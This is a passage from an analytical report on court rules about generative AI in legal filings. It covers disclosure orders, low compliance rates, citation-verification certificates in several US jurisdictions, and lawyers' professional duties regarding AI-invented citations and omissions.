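The most practical objection is that ordinary software now includes AI. Grossman and her co-authors asked in 2023 whether a lawyer who edits a brief with Grammarly must report it, and whether the duty covers legal databases that use AI to interpret searches. They predicted that search engines and word processors would soon contain language models, and they now do. Judge Fuentes replied in January 2024 that nobody had felt obliged to disclose an internet search or a spelling check, and that fears about his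 undefined term had "proved to be overblown".

His confidence now looks less justified. In May 2025 lawyers were still asking the Federal Court when a filing needs a declaration, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), which also record that changing uses of AI keep blurring the boundary. A broad trigger avoids this uncertainty. A *Standing Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia requires disclosure of AI use "in any capacity", along with a statement under penalty of perjury that the filer has independently reviewed the document. Read literally, that covers a lawyer who glanced at an AI summary above her search results. If nearly every careful filer has to disclose, disclosure no longer distinguishes a chatbot's brief from one a lawyer wrote with a modern word processor. A narrower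 trigger gives readers more information but is harder for filers to apply.

Disclosure can also carry a stigma. The Federal Court added its assurance about adverse inferences in May 2024, five months after the original notice, but the assurance binds only the court. An opponent may still mock a declared brief, and Crampton openly wanted opponents to read such briefs more closely. Lawyers who have checked everything therefore gain little from declaring and invite extra scrutiny, and those who have checked nothing have even more reason not to declare. Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, sees no cogent reason for a declaration if a human has properly verified the content. But the reader has only the filer's word for the verification, and some filers have skipped it.

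Another objection is that disclosure may reveal work product, the material a party or lawyer prepares for litigation, which American law normally protects so that the other side cannot learn their strategy. Judge Fuentes first required filers to name the AI tool and explain how they used it. In January 2024 he began requiring them to disclose only that they had used AI, and said he had never meant to compel disclosure of protected work. Dominguez Braswell (2026) later addressed part of this question in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado dispute over confidential documents. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026), the magistrate judge held that work-product protection covers a self-represented person's use of AI to prepare a case, but not the identity of the tool.

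*Morgan* did not concern a disclosure rule for filings, but its distinction between naming an AI tool and describing its use fits such rules well. The name of a chatbot reveals almost nothing, while a statement that the lawyer asked it to list the weaknesses in her client's evidence would reveal a good deal. Rules that require filers to name the tool are therefore easier to defend than rules that require them to say how they used it.

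Grossman and her co-authors' broadest objection was that courts did not need the orders. Existing rules prohibit filing invented cases, and when judges issue individual orders, lawyers must search for the right one in each case. They also feared that the orders would deter self-represented people from using tools that could help them. They preferred court-wide rules, adopted after public comment. The Northern District of Texas followed that procedure, though its rule still requires disclosure. Another judge in Judge Fuentes's district adopted their main argument and cited their article in an order reproduced by eDiscovery Today (2023). The order requires only that anyone using AI comply with Rule 11, the equivalent rule for discovery papers, and any other relevant rule.

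Judge Fuentes eventually came close to the same view. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, he withdrew his order almost a year after issuing it and told an American Bar Association panel that it was no longer necessary and was slightly burdensome. New York's statewide rule does not require disclosure. Florida's Supreme Court has barred local disclosure rules, and the state's 15th Circuit order, *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), is now marked as vacated. Florida's rule does not govern federal courts, whose judges may still require disclosure. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* calls for a certification in every filing, partly so that filers understand the risks.

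The case against disclosure orders is strongest for invented citations, which Rule 11 already covers and anyone can look up. It is weaker when it comes to informing opponents, because Rule 11 does not require filers to disclose that AI wrote the statement of facts, and an opponent who knew this might ask different questions.

### The compelled-speech challenge

On 17 April 2026, in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, Judge Wang denied a request to vacate the reference to her own standing order in the case. The plaintiff called the order inapplicable and unconstitutional. He argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, encroached on work product, and amounted to legislating from the bench. Judge Wang rejected these points in one sentence, "These arguments are without merit," in the passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's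 *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026).

The blog gives fuller reasoning than the court. It points out that courts routinely compel statements in briefs, such as word counts, certificates that the filer has sent the paper to the other side, and disclosures of who paid for an outside group's brief. Courts also restrict what lawyers may say, ordinarily without First Amendment scrutiny. The blog acknowledges that a rule forcing lawyers to express a viewpoint, such as requiring the Pledge of Allegiance in every brief, might be different.

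A trial judge's single sentence about her own order does not bind other judges. The blog's comparison to a word count is a better reason to expect similar challenges to fail, since an AI certificate states a fact about how someone prepared a document and expresses no opinion. Unlike a word count, though, a detailed account of AI use could reveal a lawyer's thinking, so work product is a more promising ground than free speech for contesting the more demanding orders.

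### How many filers comply

The Canadian Federal Court, which introduced its notice in December 2023, has published the most informative figures on how often filers declare AI use. By November 2024 it had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Crampton later put the total for 2024 at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings, or roughly one in 7,000. By May 2025 the court's last count was four or five.

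Crampton offered three explanations: people were not using AI to draft, did not know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. He doubted the first because, he said, more than half the room at conferences would raise their hands when someone asked who used AI (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). This does not measure how many filings contain AI text, because lawyers may use AI for emails or for edits the notice doesn't cover. But even if only 1% of the 2024 filings contained AI text, the court should have received about 280 declarations, and it received at most four.

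The penalties have been small. In June 2025 the court amended its guidelines to warn of costs orders and contempt proceedings, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. The same month, in *Hussein*, an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for failing to disclose AI use, which two fake citations had revealed. It was the court's first such order. In July the court removed a self-represented man's motion record from the file and ordered him to pay his opponent $500 (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*). The record relied partly on a decision that an AI tool had invented.

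In *Hussein*, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use Requirements from the Federal Court*, the court could not find some of the authorities in the applicants' papers and issued several directions asking for copies. Their lawyer said only after the last direction that he had relied on Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, and had not verified its citations.

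In both Canadian cases, the court discovered the undeclared AI use because the filing cited an invented authority. Filers who don't declare AI use run little risk of being caught if their drafts cite real cases, however much those drafts omit. In practice, courts use the notice to punish fabrication, which they could already penalise.

In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), a federal court in Texas held that the plaintiff's lawyer broke Local Rule 7.2 by not disclosing that he had used generative AI to prepare a response to a summary-judgment motion, which asks the judge to decide a case without a trial. When the plaintiff later filed a notice about the AI use, the defendant objected that she was using the notice to add arguments after the deadline. In what appears to be the same ruling, Judge Ed Kinkeade found breaches of both the disclosure rule and Rule 11. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney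 Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) notes that fake citations were not the reason for the sanction.

When compliance is so poor that only one filing in 7,000 carries a declaration, a missing declaration is almost no evidence that a person wrote the filing without AI. An opponent who checks a filing less carefully because it has no declaration is worse off than one who has never heard of the rule.

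### The example report under a disclosure rule

The Texas rule would not apply to the example report, because a social worker's report is not a brief. A rule like the Canadian one would require the report to open with a sentence saying that AI generated its content, but the invented study, the wrong attendance figure, the unexplained absences and the softened quotation would all remain.

Rules that require a check as well as disclosure would do better. Judge Arteaga's policy would require the social worker to certify that someone had checked the citations, which should remove the invented study. Judge Wang's wording would also require a human to review the AI-drafted language for accuracy. A reviewer who opened the visit notes would change 7 appointments to 11, but the order does not require the reviewer to use them, so a manager who read only the draft could sign in good faith. Neither rule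 requires anyone to look for the missing reason or to compare "uneasy" with "scared".

Crampton's hope that extra attention "could maybe" follow from disclosure is not evidence that the label makes readers more likely to find the errors. A direct test would give the same flawed report to two groups of lawyers or judges, one with the label and one without, and count the errors each group found. Any benefit should be greatest for the invented study, since the label gives an otherwise trusting reader a reason to search for it.

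The declaration could help only indirectly with the other three errors. It might make the judge more willing to believe the parents when they dispute the attendance figure or explain the missed sessions, because it offers an innocent explanation for errors in a professional's report. It would help with the softened quotation only if it prompted the child's lawyer to ask for the visit notes and the notes still existed.

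The declaration could also do harm. Even if the report had quoted the child correctly, the father's lawyer could have cited the declaration to suggest that the AI made up the words. If an agency uses an AI note-taker for every visit, every report it files will open with the same sentence, so the declaration won't help judges decide which reports to question.

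## Rules that require filers to certify their citations

A filer who signs a certificate vouches for the document or for the checks done on it, whereas a disclosure of AI use describes how the document was made. If the certificate is false, the court can punish the signer for that as well as for the underlying error.

Some certificates require the filer to state that a person checked the document, and others that it is free of a particular error, such as an invented case. If a lawyer checks nothing but happens to cite only real cases, only the first kind of certificate is false, whereas if she checks carefully but misses an invented case, only the second kind is. A judge can use a legal database to find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, but has to ask the lawyer whether anyone checked the document.

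Courts also differ in how filers must certify their citations. Some require a separate certificate, which makes filers think about whether their citations are accurate. Others treat the signature on the document as the certification, so filers cannot forget it, but those who have never read the rule certify their citations without knowing it.

### The Starr order and the Fifth Circuit's proposal

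Judge Starr's order of May 2023 required lawyers and self-represented people to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human being would check any AI-drafted language for accuracy, using print reporters (bound volumes of judgments) or traditional legal databases. The order covered all AI-drafted language, including statements of fact, but reporters and databases contain only law. Filers could not use them to check, for example, whether a driver was looking at his phone. Filers also signed the certificate at the start of a case, so it covered briefs that they might not write for another year.

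The Fifth Circuit's proposal of November 2023 would have put the certificate in each document. According to the text in The Texas Lawbook, filers who had used generative AI would have certified that all the text it generated, "including all citations and legal analysis", had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court could have struck out the document or imposed sanctions for a material misrepresentation in the certificate. The proposal did not specify what the human had to check the text against, or require the human to be the signer.

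Lawyers objected to the proposal for different reasons. Peter Winders of the firm Carlton Fields wrote in a comment to the court that it did "not address the fundamental dangers" of using generative AI (Fifth Circuit, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reports that many others thought existing rules already dealt with false content. When the court dropped the proposal, it reminded lawyers that they must check filings for "truthfulness and accuracy as the rules already require". Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge and one of Grossman's co-authors, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, and he and Grossman both hoped that other courts would follow.

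### The texts of 2026

Several courts did not follow. Four have since adopted rules or model wording, and a committee in Pennsylvania has proposed a rule.

| Text | When it applies | What the filer must check or vouch for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida Rule 2.515(d)(2) | Every signed filing, with or without AI | The legal authorities identified "exist and are accurately cited" | In force since 15 June 2026 |
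| New York model rule, in Part 161 | Papers prepared with AI, before judges who adopt the rule | Someone reviewed the paper, and it contains nothing "fabricated or fictitious" | Available to judges since 1 June 2026 |
| Connecticut rule | Filings that contain AI output | Citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produced | Adopted |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Appeal papers prepared with AI | Authorities exist, quotations are accurate and cited cases support the argument | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
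| Pennsylvania proposal | AI-generated content in court documents | Accuracy, including of citations, quotations and summaries of legal principles | Comments closed on 24 November 2026 |

In Florida, anyone who signed a filing already represented that they had read it, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they were not filing it for delay. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and a rule amendment of the same day added a clause about legal authorities. Because the clause does not mention AI, a lawyer who copies a wrong citation from an old textbook also breaches it, and a judge does not have to establish which software the lawyer used. The qualification "to the best of the signer's knowledge" applies only to the good grounds, so the rule, read literally, makes the signer guarantee that the authorities exist,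 however carefully she searched. A judge may still excuse an honest mistake, since sanctions are optional and the signer first gets notice and a hearing. Possible penalties for breaching any part of the representation range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

The companion order that bars local disclosure rules also bars local requirements to certify the accuracy of filings, which several circuits had imposed. The Florida Supreme Court called the circuits' orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork they created. Florida therefore replaced the broad certificates with a narrow one that applies statewide. Judges can still warn filers about AI and sanctions.

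The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets a statewide policy that courts should neither ban AI nor require filers to disclose its use. The certificate appears only in an appendix, as a model rule that judges may adopt. *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026), a court notice republished by the state bar, quotes the model rule's duty to review as if it bound every lawyer. The notice also says that judges may not impose extra requirements.

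If a judge adopts the model rule, anyone who has used AI must "carefully review" the paper and make sure it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". The signature certifies that both have been done. "Other material" could include an invented quotation or study. A real source that the paper misreports is not fabricated, though the model rule also includes a reminder that signers already certify that a paper contains no "false material factual statement". According to Mondaq, the committee behind the rule saw it as extending an existing obligation to AI, not creating a new one.

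The order also excludes material that a party offers as evidence. It lists affidavits among the papers it covers, but courts often receive affidavits as evidence, so a lawyer who uses AI to draft one could reasonably argue that the order applies or that it doesn't.

Connecticut's judges went further. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that lawyers and self-represented people must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, or risk sanctions that end the case. "Evidence" might mean exhibits that AI made, such as a generated image, or extend to an AI-drafted account of what someone said.

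The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states, had dealt with AI misuse in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), an employment case. It upheld a ruling against a self-represented woman who had complained too late, and said it would otherwise have dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing AI. Eleven citations in her brief matched no known decision and two more did not support her claims, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*.

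The court proposed its rule in September 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their papers but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that broke the existing requirements. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that defeated the Fifth Circuit's proposal, but *Moore* also gives the objectors some support, because Wolpert's court could already dismiss an appeal over invented cases. The new rule therefore mainly gives filers clearer notice.

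The Tenth Circuit's final rule, adopted on 20 November, is the first of its kind in a federal appeals court. According to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), lawyers and self-represented people must confirm that a human has checked that the authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the arguments. Factual claims must rest on the record from the lower court. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court can treat the affected argument as abandoned, strike out the document, decide the appeal against the filer, or make the filer pay. Treating the argument as abandoned is the most proportionate penalty because the filer loses only the point that the bad citation supported.

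In its proposal, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's advisory committee on AI warns that the technology can produce "inaccurate, misleading, or fabricated information", but the proposed duty apparently doesn't require filers to check for misleading content. According to Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026), filers would have to "thoroughly review" AI-generated content for accuracy and certify that they had done so, with penalties up to dismissal. *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* (Couloumbis, 2026) describes the committee's aim as keeping misleading information out of filings altogether. A duty to check accuracy may not achieve that, since an accurate sentence can mislead. The comment period has ended, and the committee can now revise the text or send it to the court's seven justices for a vote.

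Some less prominent rules have broader wording:

- The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires "a person responsible for the document" to verify any portion that AI "produced or modified". "Modified" covers the suggested edits that Canada's disclosure notice exempts.
- The Bankruptcy Appellate Panel of the Tenth Circuit's *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025) provides for striking out a pleading that is "false, exaggerated, or otherwise inaccurate" because of apparent AI use. The party then has 14 days to file a corrected one.
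- Federal Magistrate Judge Phillip Caraballo in Pennsylvania requires parties to certify that they have checked the accuracy of every AI-generated portion, as Yeary (2026) notes in a collection of such orders.

### Why the rules concentrate on citations

Judges have known for some time that AI-assisted filings contain errors other than invented cases. Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court noted in a December 2025 opinion that these filings also misrepresent real law and misstate facts (Pennsylvania Courts, 2025). The Eastern District of Texas justified its amended rule by citing filers who had not verified the "factual and legal accuracy" of AI content, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

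The rules still focus mostly on invented cases, partly because these do unusual harm. David Harris, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, told Spotlight PA (2026) that fake citations "misshape the law", since appeals courts rely on earlier decisions to settle later cases. A fake precedent that a judge adopts could affect people in other cases for years, whereas a wrong fact in one family's case mostly harms that family.

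Judges also write rules about the errors they see, and the best-known count of AI errors in court likewise includes only errors that courts noticed. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher and lecturer in France, maintains an online database of cases in which courts have identified AI hallucinations in filings. Claims Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the database listed more than 1,500 instances worldwide in June 2026, 54 of them in Florida. Henderson reports that the number of such cases fell during 2026, according to Charlotin, who credits greater awareness and better models.

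A filing enters the database only after someone notices the error and a court remarks on it. The thirteen bad citations in *Moore* met both conditions because the judges could look them up. If the same brief had left out a sentence from an interview, the judges would have had nothing to look up. The total therefore undercounts even invented citations and provides almost no information about omissions.

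Greater awareness and better models should both reduce fabrication, but neither Charlotin's figures nor his explanation for the decline shows whether AI drafts now leave out fewer material facts.

### Real cases, badly used

Suppose that a landlord's lawyer uses AI to write a brief about a tenant's deposit and cites a decision that exists.

Suppose a brief correctly quotes a sentence from a decision, "The landlord may keep the deposit whenever rent is late," but the judge was summarising the landlord's argument before rejecting it. Florida's rule would apply only if "accurately cited" means that the authority supports the point. The court did not define the phrase, which could equally mean that the name, page and quoted words are correct. New York's model certificate would be true because nothing in the brief is fabricated. The Tenth Circuit's rule clearly covers this case, since the decision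 does not support the argument. An order from the municipal court in Thornton, Colorado, also covers it, warning that the court will reject apparently AI-generated motions that misrepresent legal holdings (City of Thornton, 2026).

A model can easily make this mistake, and a second model may miss it. In the Korean test described earlier, an AI checker accepted a summary that credited the Supreme Court with reasoning the court had rejected.

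**A holding without its exception.** The decision allowed landlords to keep a deposit for unpaid rent unless they had failed to give the tenant a written statement. The brief omits the exception, and this landlord gave no statement. The omission is material under the add-back test, because the landlord loses if the exception is included. Florida's and New York's wording would probably not cover the omission. Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, the answer depends on how the checker works, because the decision supports the brief's general sentence but not this landlord's argument. Pennsylvania's wording is the most useful here, because it requires filers to check summaries of legal principles, and a summary without a decisive exception is inaccurate.

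**A missing adverse decision.** The brief describes the decision and its exception fairly, but omits a ruling the same court made for a tenant a year later on nearly identical facts. None of the five texts requires the lawyer to look for the later ruling. Florida's clause explicitly covers only the authorities "identified" in the filing, and the others also start from what the document contains. If the lawyer asked the AI tool only for cases that favor landlords, she may not know about the later ruling. Lawyers have a professional duty to tell the court about some adverse decisions, but an accurate citation certificate is not evidence that they have done so.

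### The example report under certification rules

Most of these rules would not apply to the example report, either because a social worker is not a party or because the report is evidence. We can test the wording alone by assuming that she signs and files the report under each rule.

| Wording | Invented study | 7 appointments instead of 11 | Missing reason for the father's absences | "Uneasy" for "scared" |
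|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida: legal authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York model: nothing fabricated or fictitious | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Connecticut: verify citations, authorities and evidence from AI | Covered | Covered if the report counts as such evidence | Not covered | Unclear |
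| Pennsylvania: review AI content for accuracy | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Bankruptcy panel: false, exaggerated or otherwise inaccurate | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if "otherwise inaccurate" includes understatement |

Florida's new clause would not even remove the invented study, because a study of children is not a legal authority. The signer would still represent that she had read the report and that there were good grounds for it, but she could honestly believe both. None of the texts instructs a checker to open the visit notes, so even where the table marks the attendance figure as covered, the signer could check that the report uses 7 throughout and then sign.

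The Tenth Circuit's rule would apply later, to a brief on appeal. Suppose the family court accepts the report and the father's lawyer writes in the brief that the mother attended only 7 appointments. The lawyer checks the claim against the record, finds the figure in the report and truthfully confirms that the record supports it. A rule that facts must rest on the record therefore lets lawyers repeat an error once it has entered the record.

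If Pennsylvania moved "misleading" from its warning into its duty, the proposal would cover the missing reason as well as the softened quotation.

### The case for narrow rules

Courts have good reasons to ask filers to certify only that the cases they cite exist. A filer without legal training can understand this requirement and usually meet it with a free online search. A self-represented person is much less likely to predict correctly what a judge will find misleading.

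Narrow rules also cost less to follow. For a brief with 30 citations, for example, confirming that the cases exist takes one hour at two minutes each. Reading enough of each judgment to confirm that it supports the point might take 15 minutes a case, or seven and a half hours in total. At $300 an hour, the client pays $300 for the existence check and $2,250 for the fuller one. Careful lawyers already do the longer check, but a court that requires every filer to certify it makes access too expensive for some people.

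A narrow certificate is also easier to enforce. A judge can check whether a cited case exists without seeing the lawyer's prompts, notes or conversations with the client, so disputes about work product do not arise. A ban on misleading filings would be much harder to administer, because briefs are supposed to be one-sided and each party in a hard-fought case usually thinks the other's brief is misleading. Opponents could turn every disagreement about emphasis into a motion for sanctions, the kind of side litigation that worried the judges in *Golden Eagle*. A severe penalty is also fairer when the certificate is narrow, because filers can easily comply with it.

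Filers' broader duties still apply where a court adopts a narrow rule. Florida's court expressly kept its existing powers to impose sanctions, and federal filers remain subject to Rule 11.

These arguments are strongest for briefs, where the opponent can read the cited judgments and find any misuse. When a document draws on private notes or interviews, checking that the sources exist takes little effort but does not remove much of the risk.

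Better models further weaken the case for requiring filers to certify only their citations. Software can already compare a list of citations with a database, and if invented cases keep getting rarer, the certificate will cover a shrinking share of the errors in AI drafts. Filers may also assume that checking the citations is enough. No study has measured whether they do, but a lawyer with an hour left before a deadline has an obvious reason to spend it on the check she must certify.

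Florida's ban on local requirements is the hardest part of the narrow approach to defend. A single statewide rule for citations spares lawyers from looking up each circuit's order. But the ban also covers certificates about the accuracy of information, so a Florida family court that received many AI-drafted reports could not require authors to certify that they had checked the reports against their notes.

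## Lawyers' professional duties and bar guidance

A lawyer who files a document answers to her professional regulator as well as to the judge. Professional conduct rules predate generative AI, apply whatever software she used, and cover more than citations. Some require her to tell the court things that hurt her client. But several of these duties depend on what she knows, so they may not apply to something the draft left out if she never read the source.

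### Candour under the American rules

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national membership body, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind nobody until a state adopts them, and nearly every state has adopted some version. Rule 3.3 deals with candour to courts. Under paragraph (a), which Bradford Tax Institute's *Rule 3.3* reproduces, a lawyer must not knowingly:

1. make a false statement of fact or law to the court, or fail to correct a false statement of material fact or law that she made earlier;
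2. fail to disclose legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that she knows is directly adverse to her client, if the other side has not disclosed it;
3. offer evidence that she knows is false.

The landlord's lawyer in the earlier example left out a later ruling in favour of a tenant. If that ruling controls the case and she knows about it, Rule 3.3 requires her to cite it unless the tenant's lawyer already has. If she asked an AI tool only for cases that favour landlords and never came across the ruling, she has not broken the rule.

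Rule 3.3 contains no similar duty to volunteer unhelpful facts, because the other side is supposed to present them. But its official comments, as published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, recognise circumstances where "failure to make a disclosure is the equivalent of an affirmative misrepresentation", without listing them. The comment to Rule 4.1, in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Truthfulness in statements to others*, is more specific and counts "partially true but misleading statements or omissions" as possible misrepresentations. That fits a reframed or incomplete draft well, but Rule 4.1 covers statements to third persons, not to courts.

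Rule 3.3(d) goes much further for hearings that only one side attends, such as an application for an emergency order. The lawyer must tell the judge all the material facts she knows, helpful or not, so that the judge can make an informed decision. This comes closer to requiring a coverage check than any court certificate on AI does, but it too extends only to facts "known to the lawyer". The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, which a disciplinary body may infer from the circumstances.

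The comments to Rule 3.3 mention a "reasonably diligent inquiry", but only for assertions a lawyer makes on her own knowledge, as in her own affidavit. New York also has a criminal statute that lets victims recover triple damages from a deceitful lawyer. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* points out that the statute requires "intent to deceive", so it doesn't cover a lawyer who simply didn't check.

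### The English equivalents

The Bar Standards Board regulates barristers in England and Wales. Its Handbook forbids them to mislead the court knowingly or recklessly, and its guidance describes recklessness as indifference to whether something is true. A barrister who files an AI summary without caring whether it is right could therefore breach the rule even if they know of no error. Barristers must also take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions and legislation before the court, including those that hurt their client's case. The landlord's lawyer would find it harder to defend their conduct under this rule, since asking only for favourable cases is not a reasonable step towards finding the others.

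The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code is broader in one respect. Paragraph 1.4 forbids solicitors to mislead the court by their own "acts or omissions", or by going along with someone else's, and it does not mention whether they do so knowingly. A separate paragraph on drawing the court's attention to relevant cases covers only cases the solicitor is aware of.

The strictest English duty is the full and frank disclosure that applicants owe the court when they apply without notice, meaning that the other side does not know about the hearing. In *Brink's Mat v Elcombe* (1988), the Court of Appeal held that this duty covers both the facts the applicant knew and those the applicant would have learned by making proper inquiries. The court, not the applicant or the lawyers, decides what is material. A judge who discovers an omission can cancel the order, even if the omission was innocent.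 An earlier decision, *Siporex v Comdel* (1986), required applicants to identify the main points for and against their application, not merely attach a pile of documents.

| Duty | Does it cover missing material? | Does it depend on knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 3.3(a), false statements | Only where silence amounts to misrepresentation | Yes |
| Model Rule 3.3(a), adverse authority | Yes, for controlling law that is directly adverse | Yes |
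| Model Rule 3.3(d), one-sided hearings | Yes, for all material facts | Yes |
| Bar Standards Board, misleading the court | Where the gap misleads | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority, paragraph 1.4 | Yes, where the omission misleads | Not in its wording |
| Full and frank disclosure | Yes, for all material facts | No, it extends to what proper inquiries would reveal |

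### Whether competence and supervision close the gap

Model Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to have the skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. A lawyer can breach this rule without realising it, for example by filing an AI summary of a document she has not read.

However, lawyers owe the duty of competence to their clients, and omissions do not always hurt the client. If the AI tool had left out the fact that the driver braked, he would have a good complaint against his solicitor. It left out the phone instead, which helps him. That omission harms the other side and the judge, but neither can usually complain of incompetence on his behalf. The duty of competence therefore protects best against omissions that a lawyer already has a motive to find.

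The duty to supervise is a better fit, because it requires a firm to have a system before anything goes wrong. Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and assistants behave properly. But an individual lawyer usually answers for an assistant's misconduct only if she ordered it, or knew of it and either approved it or failed to act in time. A partner can also ask a trainee what a draft leaves out and why, but asking software works less well, since the AI checkers described earlier missed most omissions.

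Together, the two duties make it hard for a lawyer to justify not looking at the source. They do not require her to compare the source with the draft fact by fact. Most regulators hear about a breach only if somebody notices the error and complains.

### What bar guidance says about checking

The ABA's ethics committee applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It warned that a tool trained on limited, outdated or biased data might give "unreliable, incomplete, or discriminatory results". It said that before filing, lawyers should correct misstatements of law and fact, failures to include controlling authority, and misleading arguments. This is wider than the certificates in Florida and New York, and it expressly covers missing law but not missing facts.

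The opinion is weaker on how much checking is enough, which the committee thought depended on the tool and the task. It advised that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. It also thought that a tool designed for legal work might need "less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience with it gave her a reasonable basis for relying on it. An article in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance", because a lawyer who has never seen a tool invent a case may become less careful just before it does.

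The objection applies even more strongly to omissions. A lawyer eventually learns that a tool invents cases because judges and opponents tell her, but nobody tells her about facts the tool left out, so a tool that regularly omits facts can seem to her to have a perfect record. Testing a sample helps only if the sample is large and she reads the source documents for what is missing. If a tool omits a material fact from 4% of its contract summaries, a lawyer who checks 20 summaries thoroughly has a 44% chance of finding no omissions. If she then relies on the tool for 1,000 more contracts, about 40 summaries will lack a material fact.

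State and city bars have mostly concentrated on accuracy and bias:

- **Pennsylvania and Philadelphia.** The two bar associations' Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200 tells lawyers to verify that their citations exist and reflect what the cited material contains. That covers a misread case. None of its dozen headings concerns missing content.
- **New York City.** The City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5 closely follows California's first AI guidance, from 2023, which told lawyers to scrutinise output for accuracy and bias and to supplement it where necessary. "Supplement" at least implies that something may be missing. A City Bar committee has since called for a national AI framework within the Model Rules, as Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports.
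- **New York State.** The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) have separate guidelines for verifying AI-assisted work, for AI summaries of conversations and for court submissions. The glossary has an entry for "Hallucination / Fabrication" but none for omission.
- **Florida.** According to Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, a proposed opinion would bar lawyers from letting AI agents take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's own judgment. Choosing which facts a judge should see arguably needs that judgment too.

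In England, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, first published guidance on generative AI in January 2024 and has since updated it. The Council tells barristers not to rely on output without checking it, and warns that misleading the court inadvertently would count as "incompetent and grossly negligent". The Law Society, which represents solicitors, advises them to check output for accuracy and to protect client data. Both bodies treat false content as the main danger. The clearest warning in England about missing content is in the judiciary's guidance for judges, which says that AI answers may be "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading, or biased".

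### California's guidance, rules and statute

The State Bar of California has considered incomplete AI output more explicitly than other American bars. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed it to consider moving its AI guidance into the binding conduct rules. So far this has led to new guidance, unfinished rule changes and a statute.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises that competence "requires more than the mere detection and elimination" of invented results. It warns that AI output may be "false, misleading, fabricated, incomplete, or biased", and that lawyers breach their duties if they rely on it without proper scrutiny. In court papers, lawyers must verify and correct "any errors or misleading statements", which would cover a true sentence that misleads because it omits a fact. The guidance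 does not explain how to find such omissions.

California's proposed rule changes have narrowed since the first draft. The March 2026 draft, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included a comment that lawyers must independently review and verify "any output" of the technology they use. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) took its headline from that comment. The State Bar's ethics committee rewrote the comment after public feedback. The June draft (2026), which has the same title, requires professional judgment about all aspects of using AI, including "the inputs and outputs", but expressly requires verification only of cited authorities.

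The change removes the wording that most clearly covered an AI summary of an interview. The new reference to inputs is still useful because models reframe facts in response to instructions. A lawyer who asks for the most sympathetic version of a client's account has made a decision about its contents. Both drafts also include a comment on candour that requires lawyers to ensure that no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". This would cover the landlord's lawyer who quotes an argument that the judge went on to reject.

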